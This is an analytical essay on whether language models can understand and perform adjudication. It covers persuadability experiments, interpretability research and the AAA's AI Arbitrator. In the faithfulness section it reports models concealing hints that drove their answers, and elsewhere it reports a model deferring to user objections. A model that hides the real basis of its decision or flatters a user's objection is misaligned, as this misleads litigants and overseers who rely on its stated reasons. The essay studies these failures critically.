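Repeating a question exactly is an artificial test, because in court each side gets to argue. Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied how much the quality of that argument changes a language model's verdict in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*. Fuller's account of adjudication implies that a judge has to be open to persuasion, or the hearing is pointless. But if the better advocate always wins, the merits of the case no longer affect the outcome.

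They used 15 split decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges, each reading the facts and one argument per side from two different advocates. Because the researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, an advocate should win half the time if its skill makes no difference. They measured persuadability as

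p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials. If one wins 75 trials out of 100, p is 50/200, or 0.25, which is the distance from an even split.

Every judge model was persuadable. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won 63% to just over 90% of the time.

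Suttle and Lillis also swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, and the verdict changed in 11% to 58% of trials. They conclude that order matters well beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency, but the comparison they use understates that inconsistency. They report how often a model gave its most common answer when it had only the facts. If a model gives that answer 92% of the time, two runs of the same prompt can disagree in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 of cases, or about 15%. The last column below applies this calculation and assumes that adding arguments doesn't make a model less consistent.

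| Judge model | Stronger advocate's wins, most unequal pairing | Verdict changed when order reversed | Most change expected from a simple rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the order test) | 67% | 11% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer thinking | 73% | 18% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 15% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 40% |

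So argument order probably affected Claude Sonnet and GPT-5-nano, while Gemini's changes could all be random variation from asking the same question twice. The cause matters little to a litigant, because neither argument order nor random variation is a good reason to lose a case.

GPT-5-nano's results also show that a low persuadability score doesn't necessarily mean a model is judging independently. The stronger advocate won only 63% of the time when it was the judge, but it changed its verdict 82% of the time when Suttle and Lillis gave it only an argument against its initial view. It seems to have been unable to tell good arguments from bad ones, so two opposing arguments roughly cancelled out. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 changed their verdicts in fewer than 20% of these one-sided trials, which is more like holding a view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% to 18% of them, but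 in 55% to 66% when the prompt also included its earlier decision and presented the argument as a user's objection to it. The increase looks more like deference to a user than a response to the law.

It is harder to say whether good legal points or good prose won the cases. Advocates who had seen a summary of the arguments from the real litigation did slightly better in all eight direct comparisons, which suggests that the content of the arguments mattered. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, and it was also the most successful advocate before the judge models. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although it was the least successful. The judge models were probably responding to some features that the graduates didn't care about.

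None of this shows that the models are more persuadable than people, because no human judges decided the same cases. Litigants pay for good lawyers because they believe it helps. Still, a 90% win rate for the better advocate in cases that had divided appeal judges is hard to defend, especially when the other party might not be able to afford a lawyer.

### Judge Newsom's repeated queries

Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, has deliberately used repetition. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the dictionaries unhelpful and asked chatbots about the word. He described this in a separate concurring opinion, and the chatbots' answers did not decide the case.

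Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, the issue was whether a robber who points a gun at someone without touching him has "physically restrained" him. Newsom asked three chatbots ten times each what the phrase meant. The thirty answers varied in wording and detail, and he looked for a "common core" among them, as Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman recount in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*. He was not especially troubled by the variation, since thirty ordinary people would not define the phrase in identical words either.

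Newsom asked what a phrase ordinarily means, not who should win. He has also said, at a panel discussion reported by Harvard Law School, that judges should not ask ChatGPT "for the answer to the question presented in the case". Some variation in the answers may be informative for his narrower purpose. If every answer mentions force or confinement but only some mention threats, threats may lie in what Hart called the penumbra of the phrase.

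But thirty answers from three models can't be treated as the answers of thirty English speakers, because the ten from each model come from the same training data and will share its mistakes. Any common core might be common only to chatbots. Carissa Chen, who spoke on the same panel, had put 100 questions of interpretation to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries. She found that the answers shifted over time and that irrelevant remarks could change them. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour affected its answer about whether a tomato is a vegetable. She concluded that the models cannot stand in for an ordinary reader, but suggested that agreement among many of them across different prompts, as on whether a car is a vehicle, may indicate a settled meaning.

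### A close question or noise

Chen's suggestion is promising because it tests variation against something outside a single model. *Caveat Lector* (2024) raises the possibility that when a question allows several legal approaches, some or all of a model's conflicting answers are viable, and notes that lawyers differ too. That is true, but it would excuse any inconsistency unless there is a way to tell which questions are open.

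If variation in models' answers reflects the law, it should be rare on easy questions and common on questions that divide competent judges. Different models should give unstable answers to the same questions, and the balance of answers should shift with a new precedent or a changed fact but not with a remark about colours. On the evidence so far, much of the variation does not fit this pattern. Two findings suggest that some of it does reflect the law. Models show a weak tendency to be unstable on the same questions, and their contradictory opinions differed over an uncertain standard and did not rely on invented law. The vignette studies also found models more uniform than people, so their decisions are not always unstable.

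The frequency of an answer also shouldn't be treated as a probability. If a model finds for the claimant in 14 of 20 runs, that doesn't mean the claim is 70% likely to be true, or that 70% of judges would allow it. The same split could result from a doubtful witness or an ambiguous statute, and a judge would need to respond differently to each.

Random answers are the wrong way to express that a question is close. An appeal judge who finds a case difficult can say so, explain what decided it, and decide the next such case the same way. Litigants already face some luck in which judges hear their appeal, but each judge is supposed to hold the same view from one day to the next. A model could meet the fourth sign of understanding by stating in every run that the standard is ambiguous and why, even if it then had to choose a side. Twenty confident opinions that split fourteen to six don't do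 that, and someone who reads only one of them can't tell that the others disagree.

Nielsen and colleagues object that chat windows show a single answer and hide how much it might have varied. They also suspect that judges will turn to models mostly in hard cases, where the danger is greatest. A judge who has spent hours on the word "landscaping" may welcome a clear reply, and would need unusual discipline to ask nine more times to see whether the answer changes.

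## Looking inside a model for a general rule

Altered facts and repeated questions test only a model's answers, and two systems can reach the same answers by different methods. One child knows that 7 × 8 is 56 because she has memorised the table, and another because he can add up seven eights. A teacher can tell them apart by asking for 17 × 18, which isn't in the table. This kind of test is less reliable for a model trained on much of the internet, because nobody can be sure which questions are new to it. But researchers can also study the model's internal workings, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They can read every number inside a neural network, change some of them and run it again.

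### Addition on a clock face

Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so on a twelve-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. Mathematicians call this modular addition. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies small transformers (the type of network behind LLMs) that learned it. In the main example, which Beckmann and Queloz describe in detail, the clock has 113 hours. The network received sums such as 55 + 71 = 13, but no rule for working them out.

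At first the model memorised the training sums. Its accuracy on them soon reached 100%, while its accuracy on other sums stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it suddenly began to get nearly all the unseen ones right too. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking", which Power and colleagues had described in 2022.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network was computing, and it turned out to be rotation. On an ordinary clock, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so nine is 270 degrees and five is 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, and the hand points to two. The network does the same with 113 hours:

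1. It converts each number into an angle, which it stores as a cosine and a sine.
2. It combines the two angles using formulas from school trigonometry, such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. These need only multiplication and addition.
3. For every possible answer c, it turns back by c and scores how close it gets to the starting point. The score is the cosine of the remaining angle, which is 1 when c is correct.

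One circle isn't precise enough, because neighbouring answers are only about 3 degrees apart and the wrong answer next to the right one scores 0.998. The network therefore repeats the calculation on several circles, on which each step turns the hand k times as far, and adds up the scores:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

If k is 50, the neighbouring answer scores −0.94. A faster circle also gives high scores to some distant wrong answers, but those answers get low scores on other circles, and only the correct answer scores 1 on all of them.

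To check this account, the researchers disabled the rotation circuit and measured what the network could do from memory alone. They also disabled everything else and measured what the circuit could do alone. They found that the network first memorised the sums, then formed the circuit, and finally discarded the memorised sums. A training penalty on large internal numbers drove the last step, because storing thousands of separate sums requires such numbers. Accuracy jumped only during this last step. For a while, then, the network contained a working rule but still failed the test, so someone who knew only its scores would have underestimated it.

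The network is also a counterexample to the syntax monster argument's premise that a system trained on correlations can't compute anything else. But other networks solve the same problem differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that changing the training settings can produce another circuit, which researchers nicknamed the "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock". According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random numbers a network starts with determine which circles it ends up using.

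### Planets without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has learned anything like Newton's law.

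They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems it had not seen.

The researchers then adapted the model to a new task, predicting the force on each planet. Newton's law says that this force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Someone who knows the law needs very few examples to do this. Vafa and colleagues gave the model 1% of the true forces in our own solar system and trained it to predict the rest, which it did badly.

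They also trained it on forces from thousands of other solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. In five samples, the program found five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the program was given predictions from a much simpler method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

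The search program had to describe the model's predictions with a short formula even if they followed no simple law, so the strange formulas don't mean that the model had five theories of gravity. The comparison also favoured the simpler method, because the transformer had to work out the masses and velocities itself. Still, the model had evidently not organised its information about orbits in a way that made forces easy to learn.

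Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the test on three LLMs: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor, although all three models could surely have recited Newton's law. This resembles the gap between defining a concept and using it, but the models may not have known what to calculate, because the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and never mentioned force.

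A follow-up paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traced the original failure largely to the network's design. The first model divided each axis of its map into 7,000 bins and gave every bin a random code. It had to learn which bins were next to each other, and never learned this well enough to measure distances reliably. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, the network learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, so that it could no longer fit a curve to the whole orbit, it formed representations of Newtonian force.

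So a transformer can learn Newton's law. But Liu and colleagues chose the last restriction because they knew that, in Newton's physics, a planet's next position depends only on its most recent positions. Nobody knows a comparable fact about adjudication that a developer could build into a network.

The ellipse is also a general rule, and it works for planets the model has never seen, but it doesn't help with a different kind of question. Similarly, a legal AI system could learn a formula that gives the right ruling on every vehicle in the park without representing the danger to people on foot. To check whether it represents that danger, researchers could adapt the system to another question that depends on the same danger, such as how much insurance the council should require from each vehicle it admits. If the system has learned about the danger, a few examples should be enough to adapt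 it.

### Concepts, states of the world and principles

Beckmann and Queloz think that understanding means grasping connections, and their three tiers differ in what a model connects. In the lowest tier, it connects different descriptions of the same thing. Their main example is a "feature", a pattern of internal activity, that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active when the model received text about the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages, or a picture of the bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This intervention showed that the feature could affect the model's answers, whereas its activity alone might have been a by-product.

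The middle tier concerns facts, including facts that change. Othello-GPT is a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Players capture discs by surrounding them, so one move can change the colour of many squares. Researchers could still read the state of every square from the model's internal activity. When they edited that activity to match a board with one disc's colour changed, the model chose moves that were legal only on the changed board.

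Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello models, with less impressive results. Models trained to report the board often made mistakes that didn't affect which moves were legal. They seemed to retain only as much of the board as they needed to choose a move, but what they retained was still useful. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves then learned to identify which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

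A model trained to predict judgments might also represent only the facts it needs to predict the outcome. For example, it might represent whether the ambulance had a patient, but not whether the driver honestly believed that it did. That would let it predict who wins under the park rule, but not decide whether the driver had lied to the court.

In the top tier, a model grasps a principle that unifies many facts, and the clock circuit is the clearest example. But Beckmann and Queloz call a typical LLM a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which general procedures, rough shortcuts and memorised text operate side by side. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 combined an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the final digits, and got 95.

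In that example the mechanisms work together, but they can also interfere with each other. Researchers who studied simple logical arguments found a circuit that tracked whether the conclusion followed, but mechanisms that responded to the content could override it. Models were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples when one of its premises was that all "vegetations" are institutions. This could matter in court because legal premises often sound odd. For example, the law treats a company as a person for many purposes, and a model that reasons well from ordinary premises might reason poorly from that one.

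Researchers can partly separate a model's memory from its reasoning. When Merullo and colleagues removed the components of a model that mattered for only a few inputs, the model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning largely survived.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success doesn't show whether a model relies on a few unifying principles or on many shortcuts. They think people deserve more trust because we can notice a shortcut and override it. People at their best can do this, but the federal judges in the war-crimes experiment apparently didn't override their reaction to the defendant.

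They also distinguish applying a principle learned in training from finding a new one on the spot, which a judge may have to do when something like the electric scooter first appears. As evidence that LLMs are weak at this, they cite ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that each follow a different unstated rule. That evidence is out of date, since the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the model scored 97.5% on the first version. But the score doesn't show how the model finds the rules.

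### From a circuit to an understanding of law

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the clock circuit meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, because it brings thousands of sums under one principle, relies on facts of geometry and works on new cases. But a pocket calculator also adds numbers it has never added before, and hardly anyone thinks it understands arithmetic.

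Engineers gave the calculator its rule, whereas the network found its own. But if someone copied the finished network's numbers into a second machine, the copy would compute in exactly the same way without having discovered anything. Anyone who says that the network understands and the calculator doesn't must therefore say either that the copy doesn't understand or that understanding depends on something other than discovery.

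The circuit seems to supply one part of understanding. It is excellent evidence of the first sign, right answers on new problems, but no evidence of the other three. Unlike someone who understands in Hills's sense, the clock network can't follow or give an explanation, and it doesn't represent why anyone would want to add on a clock.

Extending this work from arithmetic to law is harder still. A clock with 113 hours has 12,769 possible sums, each with one correct answer that researchers can check. They also already knew the trigonometry, so they could recognise it inside the network. Nobody has a comparable formula for reasonable care that researchers could look for.

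A deeper difference is that modular addition has no exceptions, while legal rules can have them. A network that extracted the rule "no vehicles in the park" from 500 rulings and applied it as strictly as the clock circuit adds would be Hart's bad judge, because it would keep out an ambulance even when someone inside the park needed one. A compact rule is therefore a less reliable sign of understanding in law than in arithmetic.

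Researchers could look for the parts of a legal decision instead. They might find that a model separately represents the danger to walkers and the seriousness of the emergency. If so, strengthening its representation of the emergency should make it more likely to admit the ambulance without changing its ruling on the memorial truck. That would be evidence that the model weighs the two factors, even without a formula for the weights.

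*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) covers a task closer to legal reasoning than addition is. The researchers give a model some facts and rules, then change one fact or one rule. By copying internal activity from one run into the other, they can locate the components that read the facts, read the rules and select which rule to apply. In the park example, this could help reveal how a model gets from "cars are vehicles" to "the car must stay out", but not whether it could recognise when to make an exception to the rule.

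### Legal factors inside three small models

Research of this kind on law has barely begun. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) notes that very little interpretability work has examined reasoning outside mathematics. The most direct study of legal concepts is *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026), which looked inside three small open models for all 26 of the factors that CATO uses to compare trade-secret disputes, such as whether the plaintiff took security measures.

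An AI model wrote thousands of passages about invented businesses, each two to four sentences long. Nearly all the passages contained a factor. Zhang and Ashley ran them through the three models and recorded the models' internal activity. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity alone whether a given factor was present. They measured the chance that the classifier would rank a passage with the factor above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. For every factor in every model, the best score was at least 0.998. Even a single feature, chosen separately for each factor, scored between 0.86 and 1.00.

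However, a program that only counted words and pairs of words did almost as well. The passages about missing security measures often contained phrases like "no access controls", which a program can recognise without understanding trade secrets. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that their test doesn't separate a factor from the wording that expresses it. They suggest adding passages with similar wording but different legal facts, such as a case where someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures.

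In the smallest model, the same feature was the best single indicator both that a competitor *could* have learned the secret by taking the product apart and that the defendant *did* learn it that way. A court would treat those as separate facts. The scores are a poor guide to whether a feature can separate them, because only about 1 in 28 of the comparison passages for "did" were about "could". A feature that confused the two completely would score only about 0.02 lower. The models' full internal activity scored too high to have confused them completely, so it carried some information about the difference, but so did the word counts.

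Zhang and Ashley also did not change any of the features to find out whether the models' answers depended on them, though they propose doing so in future work. Their experiment is therefore closer to finding that the bridge feature becomes active than to making Claude claim to be a bridge. Until someone tests such changes, we know that these models contain information about legal factors, but not that they use it to compare cases.

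### Do the written reasons drive the answer?

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and reading it seems an easier way to find out how they decide. Posner doubted that a model's stated reasons are its real motivations, and AI researchers have tested similar doubts outside law. They call reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer.

One common test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark suggesting a particular answer. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned doing so less than 20% of the time. Suppose the file on the electric scooter contains a clerk's note that the council usually wins. A model might rule for the council because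 of the note but write a judgment about noise and safety, so the rider would have no chance to respond to the real reason he lost.

The 20% figure doesn't mean that four fifths of all machine reasoning is false. A model can use a hint without writing about it, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing down the steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings from 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and findings from 2026 that reasoning can be "performative", with the model continuing to write long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* likewise argues that a task's difficulty affects how much the written steps matter.

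Models that reason in steps may also be more faithful than those that don't. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts. But that comparison used only one type of hint, on multiple-choice questions.

The difficulty of a legal case doesn't force a model to rely on the reasons it writes. A model that skips the steps of a long calculation will probably get it wrong, but if good judges could decide the scooter case either way, a model can produce a respectable result without doing any of the reasoning. This matters because litigants most need the written reasons to be real in hard cases.

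*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions for faithful reasoning: it should be sufficient to determine the answer, complete in including everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and necessary, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer. Reasoning that excludes the ambulance because it had no patient would be incomplete if the driver's surname had also influenced the result.

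Courts can probably tolerate some failures of necessity. An experienced judge may see at once that a car has to stay out of the park, but not write her reasons until that evening. The written text didn't cause her decision, but the reasons it gives may have. The parties care whether she would have decided differently if those reasons had not applied.

*Position* (2026) describes a test closer to this concern. Researchers change the factor in the prompt that was decisive according to a model's reasoning, then check whether the new answer is the one that reasoning implied. In effect, this tests for the second sign of understanding. Developers could also use the test in training, to reward models whose reasons predict their decisions. That could make a model more consistent without improving its reasons. A model that always ruled against people with foreign surnames, and gave the surname as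 its reason, would pass.

The test can also miss an influence that the reasoning never mentions. To find one, researchers have to vary facts that the model didn't call decisive, as Spamann and Klöhn did when they gave judges a sympathetic or an unsympathetic defendant. The parties to a dispute could try this on a commercial system even if its internal workings are secret, but they would need to be able to run the same case many times and to guess which facts might have mattered.

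## An arbitration service that uses AI to draft awards

The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit organisation founded in 1926, already runs a commercial system called the AI Arbitrator that drafts decisions in real disputes. It opened the service in November 2025 to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The name "AI Arbitrator" is a little misleading, because a human arbitrator reviews every draft and signs the award. Dividing a judge's work between software and a person in this way makes it easier to ask which parts need a person and why.

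### A dispute about a roof

Suppose a general contractor hires a roofer to replace the roof of an apartment building. She finds rotten boards under the old tiles. Under her contract, the contractor pays for extra work only if it has signed a written order beforehand. The site manager texts her, "Go ahead, we'll sort out the paperwork later." She replaces the boards and bills $18,000, and the contractor refuses to pay because it never signed an order.

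Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the roofer files her claim online, uploads the contract and pays $2,500. The contractor has ten business days to agree to the process. If it declines, and the contract already provides for arbitration by the association, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. If it accepts, the roofer has ten business days to submit a written statement, her evidence and any legal authority. The contractor then has ten business days to answer, and she has ten more to reply, with no hearing at any stage.

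The software summarises the claims, exhibits and law. According to the association's page on the *AI Arbitrator*, the parties can correct these summaries. If the software has described the site manager's text as a message about scheduling, the roofer can correct that at this stage. The software then writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues. Both parties can comment on this account for the human arbitrator to consider.

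The software also selects the arbitrator who will check its work, choosing from the association's roster. The rules give no criteria for the choice. She must disclose anything that might raise doubts about her impartiality. If a party objects to her on grounds such as bias, the association removes her and the software appoints someone else.

Next, the software lists the legal issues. In the roofer's case, these might be whether a text message counts as a signed written order and, if it doesn't, whether the contractor gave up its right to insist on one by telling the roofer to go ahead. The arbitrator can edit the list and comment on the software's analysis of each issue. The software then drafts an award with brief reasons, and the arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it.

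The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. After issuing it, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. Without extensions or a counterclaim, all the deadlines add up to 45 business days, or about nine weeks, plus the time allowed for comments.

### Which parts a person keeps

| Part of adjudication | What the software does | What people do |
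|---|---|---|
| Hearing both sides | Summarises claims, exhibits and legal authority | The parties write the submissions and correct the summaries |
| Finding the facts | Builds a timeline and analyses the documents | The arbitrator can reject the analysis |
| Choosing and interpreting the norms | Lists the issues and analyses each one | The arbitrator edits the list and comments on the analysis |
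| Reaching a result | Drafts an award | The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it |
| Giving reasons | Writes brief reasons | The arbitrator adopts or replaces them |
| Making the result binding | Nothing | The parties consent beforehand and the arbitrator signs |

The software has a role in every row except the last. In the four rows above it, how much the arbitrator contributes depends on how carefully she reads. The association tells the public that the software "does not make case decisions on its own", while under its rules the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI Arbitrator. Both statements can be true if the review is thorough. Still, an arbitrator who starts from a finished draft already has an answer in front of her, unlike one who starts from the file.

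Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* complained in March 2026 that the association had published no firm guidance on how deeply the human must review the submissions and the award. The association's general guidance on arbitrators' use of AI, from March 2025, requires them to check AI output against primary sources and keep complete control over decisions, according to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026). That duty is sensible, but the fee may limit how much checking an arbitrator can do. The $2,500 has to cover both the association's administration and the arbitrator's pay. If half went to an arbitrator who charged $400 an hour, it would pay for about three hours of work.

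Three hours may be enough for the roof dispute, but as the Polish exam showed, errors in a machine-written judgment can be hard to spot without a close reading. Knowing how often the association's arbitrators change the result in a draft would help, though a low figure could mean either good drafts or careless reviewers. The association could learn more by giving arbitrators practice drafts, each with a serious error planted in it, and counting how many errors they catch.

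Another provision could hurt people without lawyers. It limits the software and the arbitrator to the positions, arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions. Suppose the roofer writes her own statement and never argues that the contractor gave up its right to a signed order. Read strictly, the rule would stop the arbitrator from deciding on that ground, even if the arbitrator and the software had both noticed it. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Faster. Better. Smarter*, smaller companies and self-represented parties make up nearly 40% of its commercial and construction cases.

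### What 1,500 awards can teach

The American Arbitration Association says it trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with help from arbitrators and construction lawyers, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). The association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* adds that the system works from defined collections of documents and uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and then puts them into the model's prompt.

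Bridget McCormack, who led the association until October 2026, said that the system "has practiced in the process" because its developers trained it on real awards. But reading 1,500 awards is more like studying than practising, since an award gives the arbitrator's conclusions and leaves out most of the arbitrator's doubts. As with the 500 rulings about vehicles in the park, a system might learn from the awards why contractors insist on signed orders (so that nobody surprises them with a bill), or only that claimants without a signed order usually lose.

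Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, quotes a speaker who says the system "is designed to replicate a human judgment". The system could reach the same result as a human without using the same reasons. To find out, someone would have to change facts in the roofer's file. If the site manager sent his text a week after the roofer finished the boards, she could no longer say she had relied on it, and a good analysis should change. The analysis should stay the same if he sent the text at noon instead of nine.

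The parties' corrections are a more limited check. Mayer Brown observes that parties often feel a judge hasn't grasped their evidence or arguments, and this step lets them find out whether the summary is right. An accurate summary of the roofer's argument shows that the software has processed her statement well, but it is little evidence about the legal analysis, which the parties never see. They don't see the draft award either, though parties to an ordinary arbitration don't usually see the arbitrator's drafts.

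The association says in its account of the *AI Arbitrator*'s guardrails that it evaluates the system for reliability and possible bias, but as of October 2026 it does not seem to have published any results. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which the association posted in October 2025, says that documents-only construction disputes are resolved 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, based on early testing. These are the association's own figures, and they don't measure whether the awards were right. Outsiders can't easily check that, because the association keeps the awards confidential.

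In 2026 the association extended the service to commercial disputes, but still only to two-party cases decided on documents alone. The extension may be justified, but without published accuracy figures, the case for it depends on trust in the association.

### Judging as part of a human practice

Some writers hold that judging requires taking part in a human practice. If they are right, software that drafts an award isn't judging, however good the draft is. Paar emphasises social skills, fact-finding and justification; Meliniotis emphasises responsible judgment; van Grunsven emphasises moral perception; and Zheng emphasises the openness of interpretation. The roof dispute helps show how much can be proved from each of these ideas.

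Fact-finding becomes a social task when the parties' stories conflict. Suppose the site manager says his text was about a different building, and the roofer says he phoned to confirm that he meant hers. At a hearing, a judge could ask each of them about the call, notice if the manager misunderstood a question, and calm the roofer if she lost her temper. Quinn Emanuel, another law firm, lists judging credibility among the tasks that need "a uniquely human form of judgment". The association avoided the problem by excluding disputes that depend on live witnesses.

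This limits the service, but it doesn't show that all adjudication depends on social skill. Human arbitrators decide plenty of disputes on documents alone, and that still counts as adjudication. The human advantage with witnesses may also be smaller than lawyers think, since psychologists have repeatedly found that people do little better than chance at telling from someone's manner whether he is lying. But a documents-only decider does need to notice when the documents aren't enough. If the phone call matters and the file contains only two conflicting statements about it, somebody should send the case to a hearing, and the rules leave that to the parties and the association.

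Moral perception means seeing what matters in a situation before anyone has stated a rule about it. Suppose heavy rain was due that night and families were living under the open roof. The contract doesn't mention weather, but someone who has slept in a room with a leaking ceiling may see immediately that the roofer could hardly wait three days for a signature, and this changes how they see the whole dispute.

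If moral perception is the ability to pick out such facts, researchers can test a system for it by changing the case so that the job falls in a dry month or the building is empty. If it also requires having been cold and wet, the argument becomes a version of the one about consciousness and has the same difficulties. Seeing the people in a case vividly can also mislead a judge, as it may have in the war-crimes experiment.

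The argument from open interpretation holds that the meaning of legal words is never fully settled. Twenty years ago, few builders would have called a text message a "written order". They now approve so much by phone that the phrase may be coming to include text messages. Its meaning changes as people who work under such contracts argue about the words and gradually accept a new reading. According to this argument, a system trained on old awards can only continue the old readings.

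The first half of this is plausible, but the second half doesn't follow. A system could propose a reading that no arbitrator has adopted, as a law student could, but neither can make anyone else accept it. A confidential award adds almost nothing to the public argument about what "written order" means, whoever drafts it. The greater danger is probably discretion flattening, since one system could give the phrase the same reading in thousands of awards.

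That leaves justification and responsibility. Printing reasons may not be enough to justify a decision to the contractor, because somebody has to take responsibility for them. In *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (June 2026), the American Arbitration Association concedes that AI lacks the "lived legal judgment, professional responsibility, or institutional accountability" of a human arbitrator, and gives this as the reason the human remains responsible for the award.

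Her responsibility is limited, though. By using the rules, the parties agree that they can't hold her or the association liable for anything connected with the arbitration, and that they won't call her to testify about it. Arbitrators in the United States generally have immunity anyway. A court can still set the award aside if she was corrupt or evidently biased, the association can remove her for carelessness during the case, and other people can think less of her. She can also be ashamed of a bad award. A developer can correct or withdraw a faulty AI system, but that is different from blaming it.

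### Understanding, responsibility and authority

Arguments of this kind can treat three different claims as one: that a system doesn't understand a dispute, that nobody can hold it responsible for the result, and that it has no authority to decide. Human examples show that each can be true without the others.

Understanding a case is separate from having authority over it or responsibility for its outcome. An arbitrator who signs the roofer's award without reading it has the authority to decide and is responsible for what she signs, but she understands nothing about the roof. A retired judge who reads the same file out of curiosity may understand it perfectly without having any authority or responsibility. If the association removes an arbitrator because her cousin works for the contractor, she loses her authority over the case but still understands it as well as she did before.

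The association's own products separate authority from competence in the same way. In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which uses "the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator" to give one party a simulated decision. The roofer could upload her papers, read how an arbitrator might decide, and then settle, but the simulated decision binds nobody. If the two products produced identical paragraphs about her text message, only the ones in the award could cost the contractor money, because the parties consented to the award and a person signed it. The rules also let the parties choose an advisory award at the start, in which case even the human arbitrator's decision isn't binding, though the arbitrator understands the dispute just as well.

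Legal barriers to a machine judge mostly concern authority, so a system could understand adjudication without being entitled to adjudicate. French law allows only a natural person to serve as arbitrator in a domestic case. The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI in private dispute resolution as high-risk when the outcome has legal effects. This classification imposes extra duties rather than a ban, but according to the Act's preamble, final decisions must remain a human activity. Repealing such provisions would not improve any system's understanding, and a legislature could keep them even if a system understood adjudication better than any judge, perhaps because citizens want to be judged by people whom they can vote out, appeal to or at least argue with.

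People who see judging as participation may find this separation too quick. They could say that understanding adjudication means knowing what it is to owe someone a reason, and that an entity that can't owe anything can't know this. An example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz partly answers them. A meat-eater who tells a vegetarian friend not to eat a dish because it contains meat reasons correctly from a norm he doesn't share. Similarly, a historian can explain what a Roman judge owed the parties without owing them anything.

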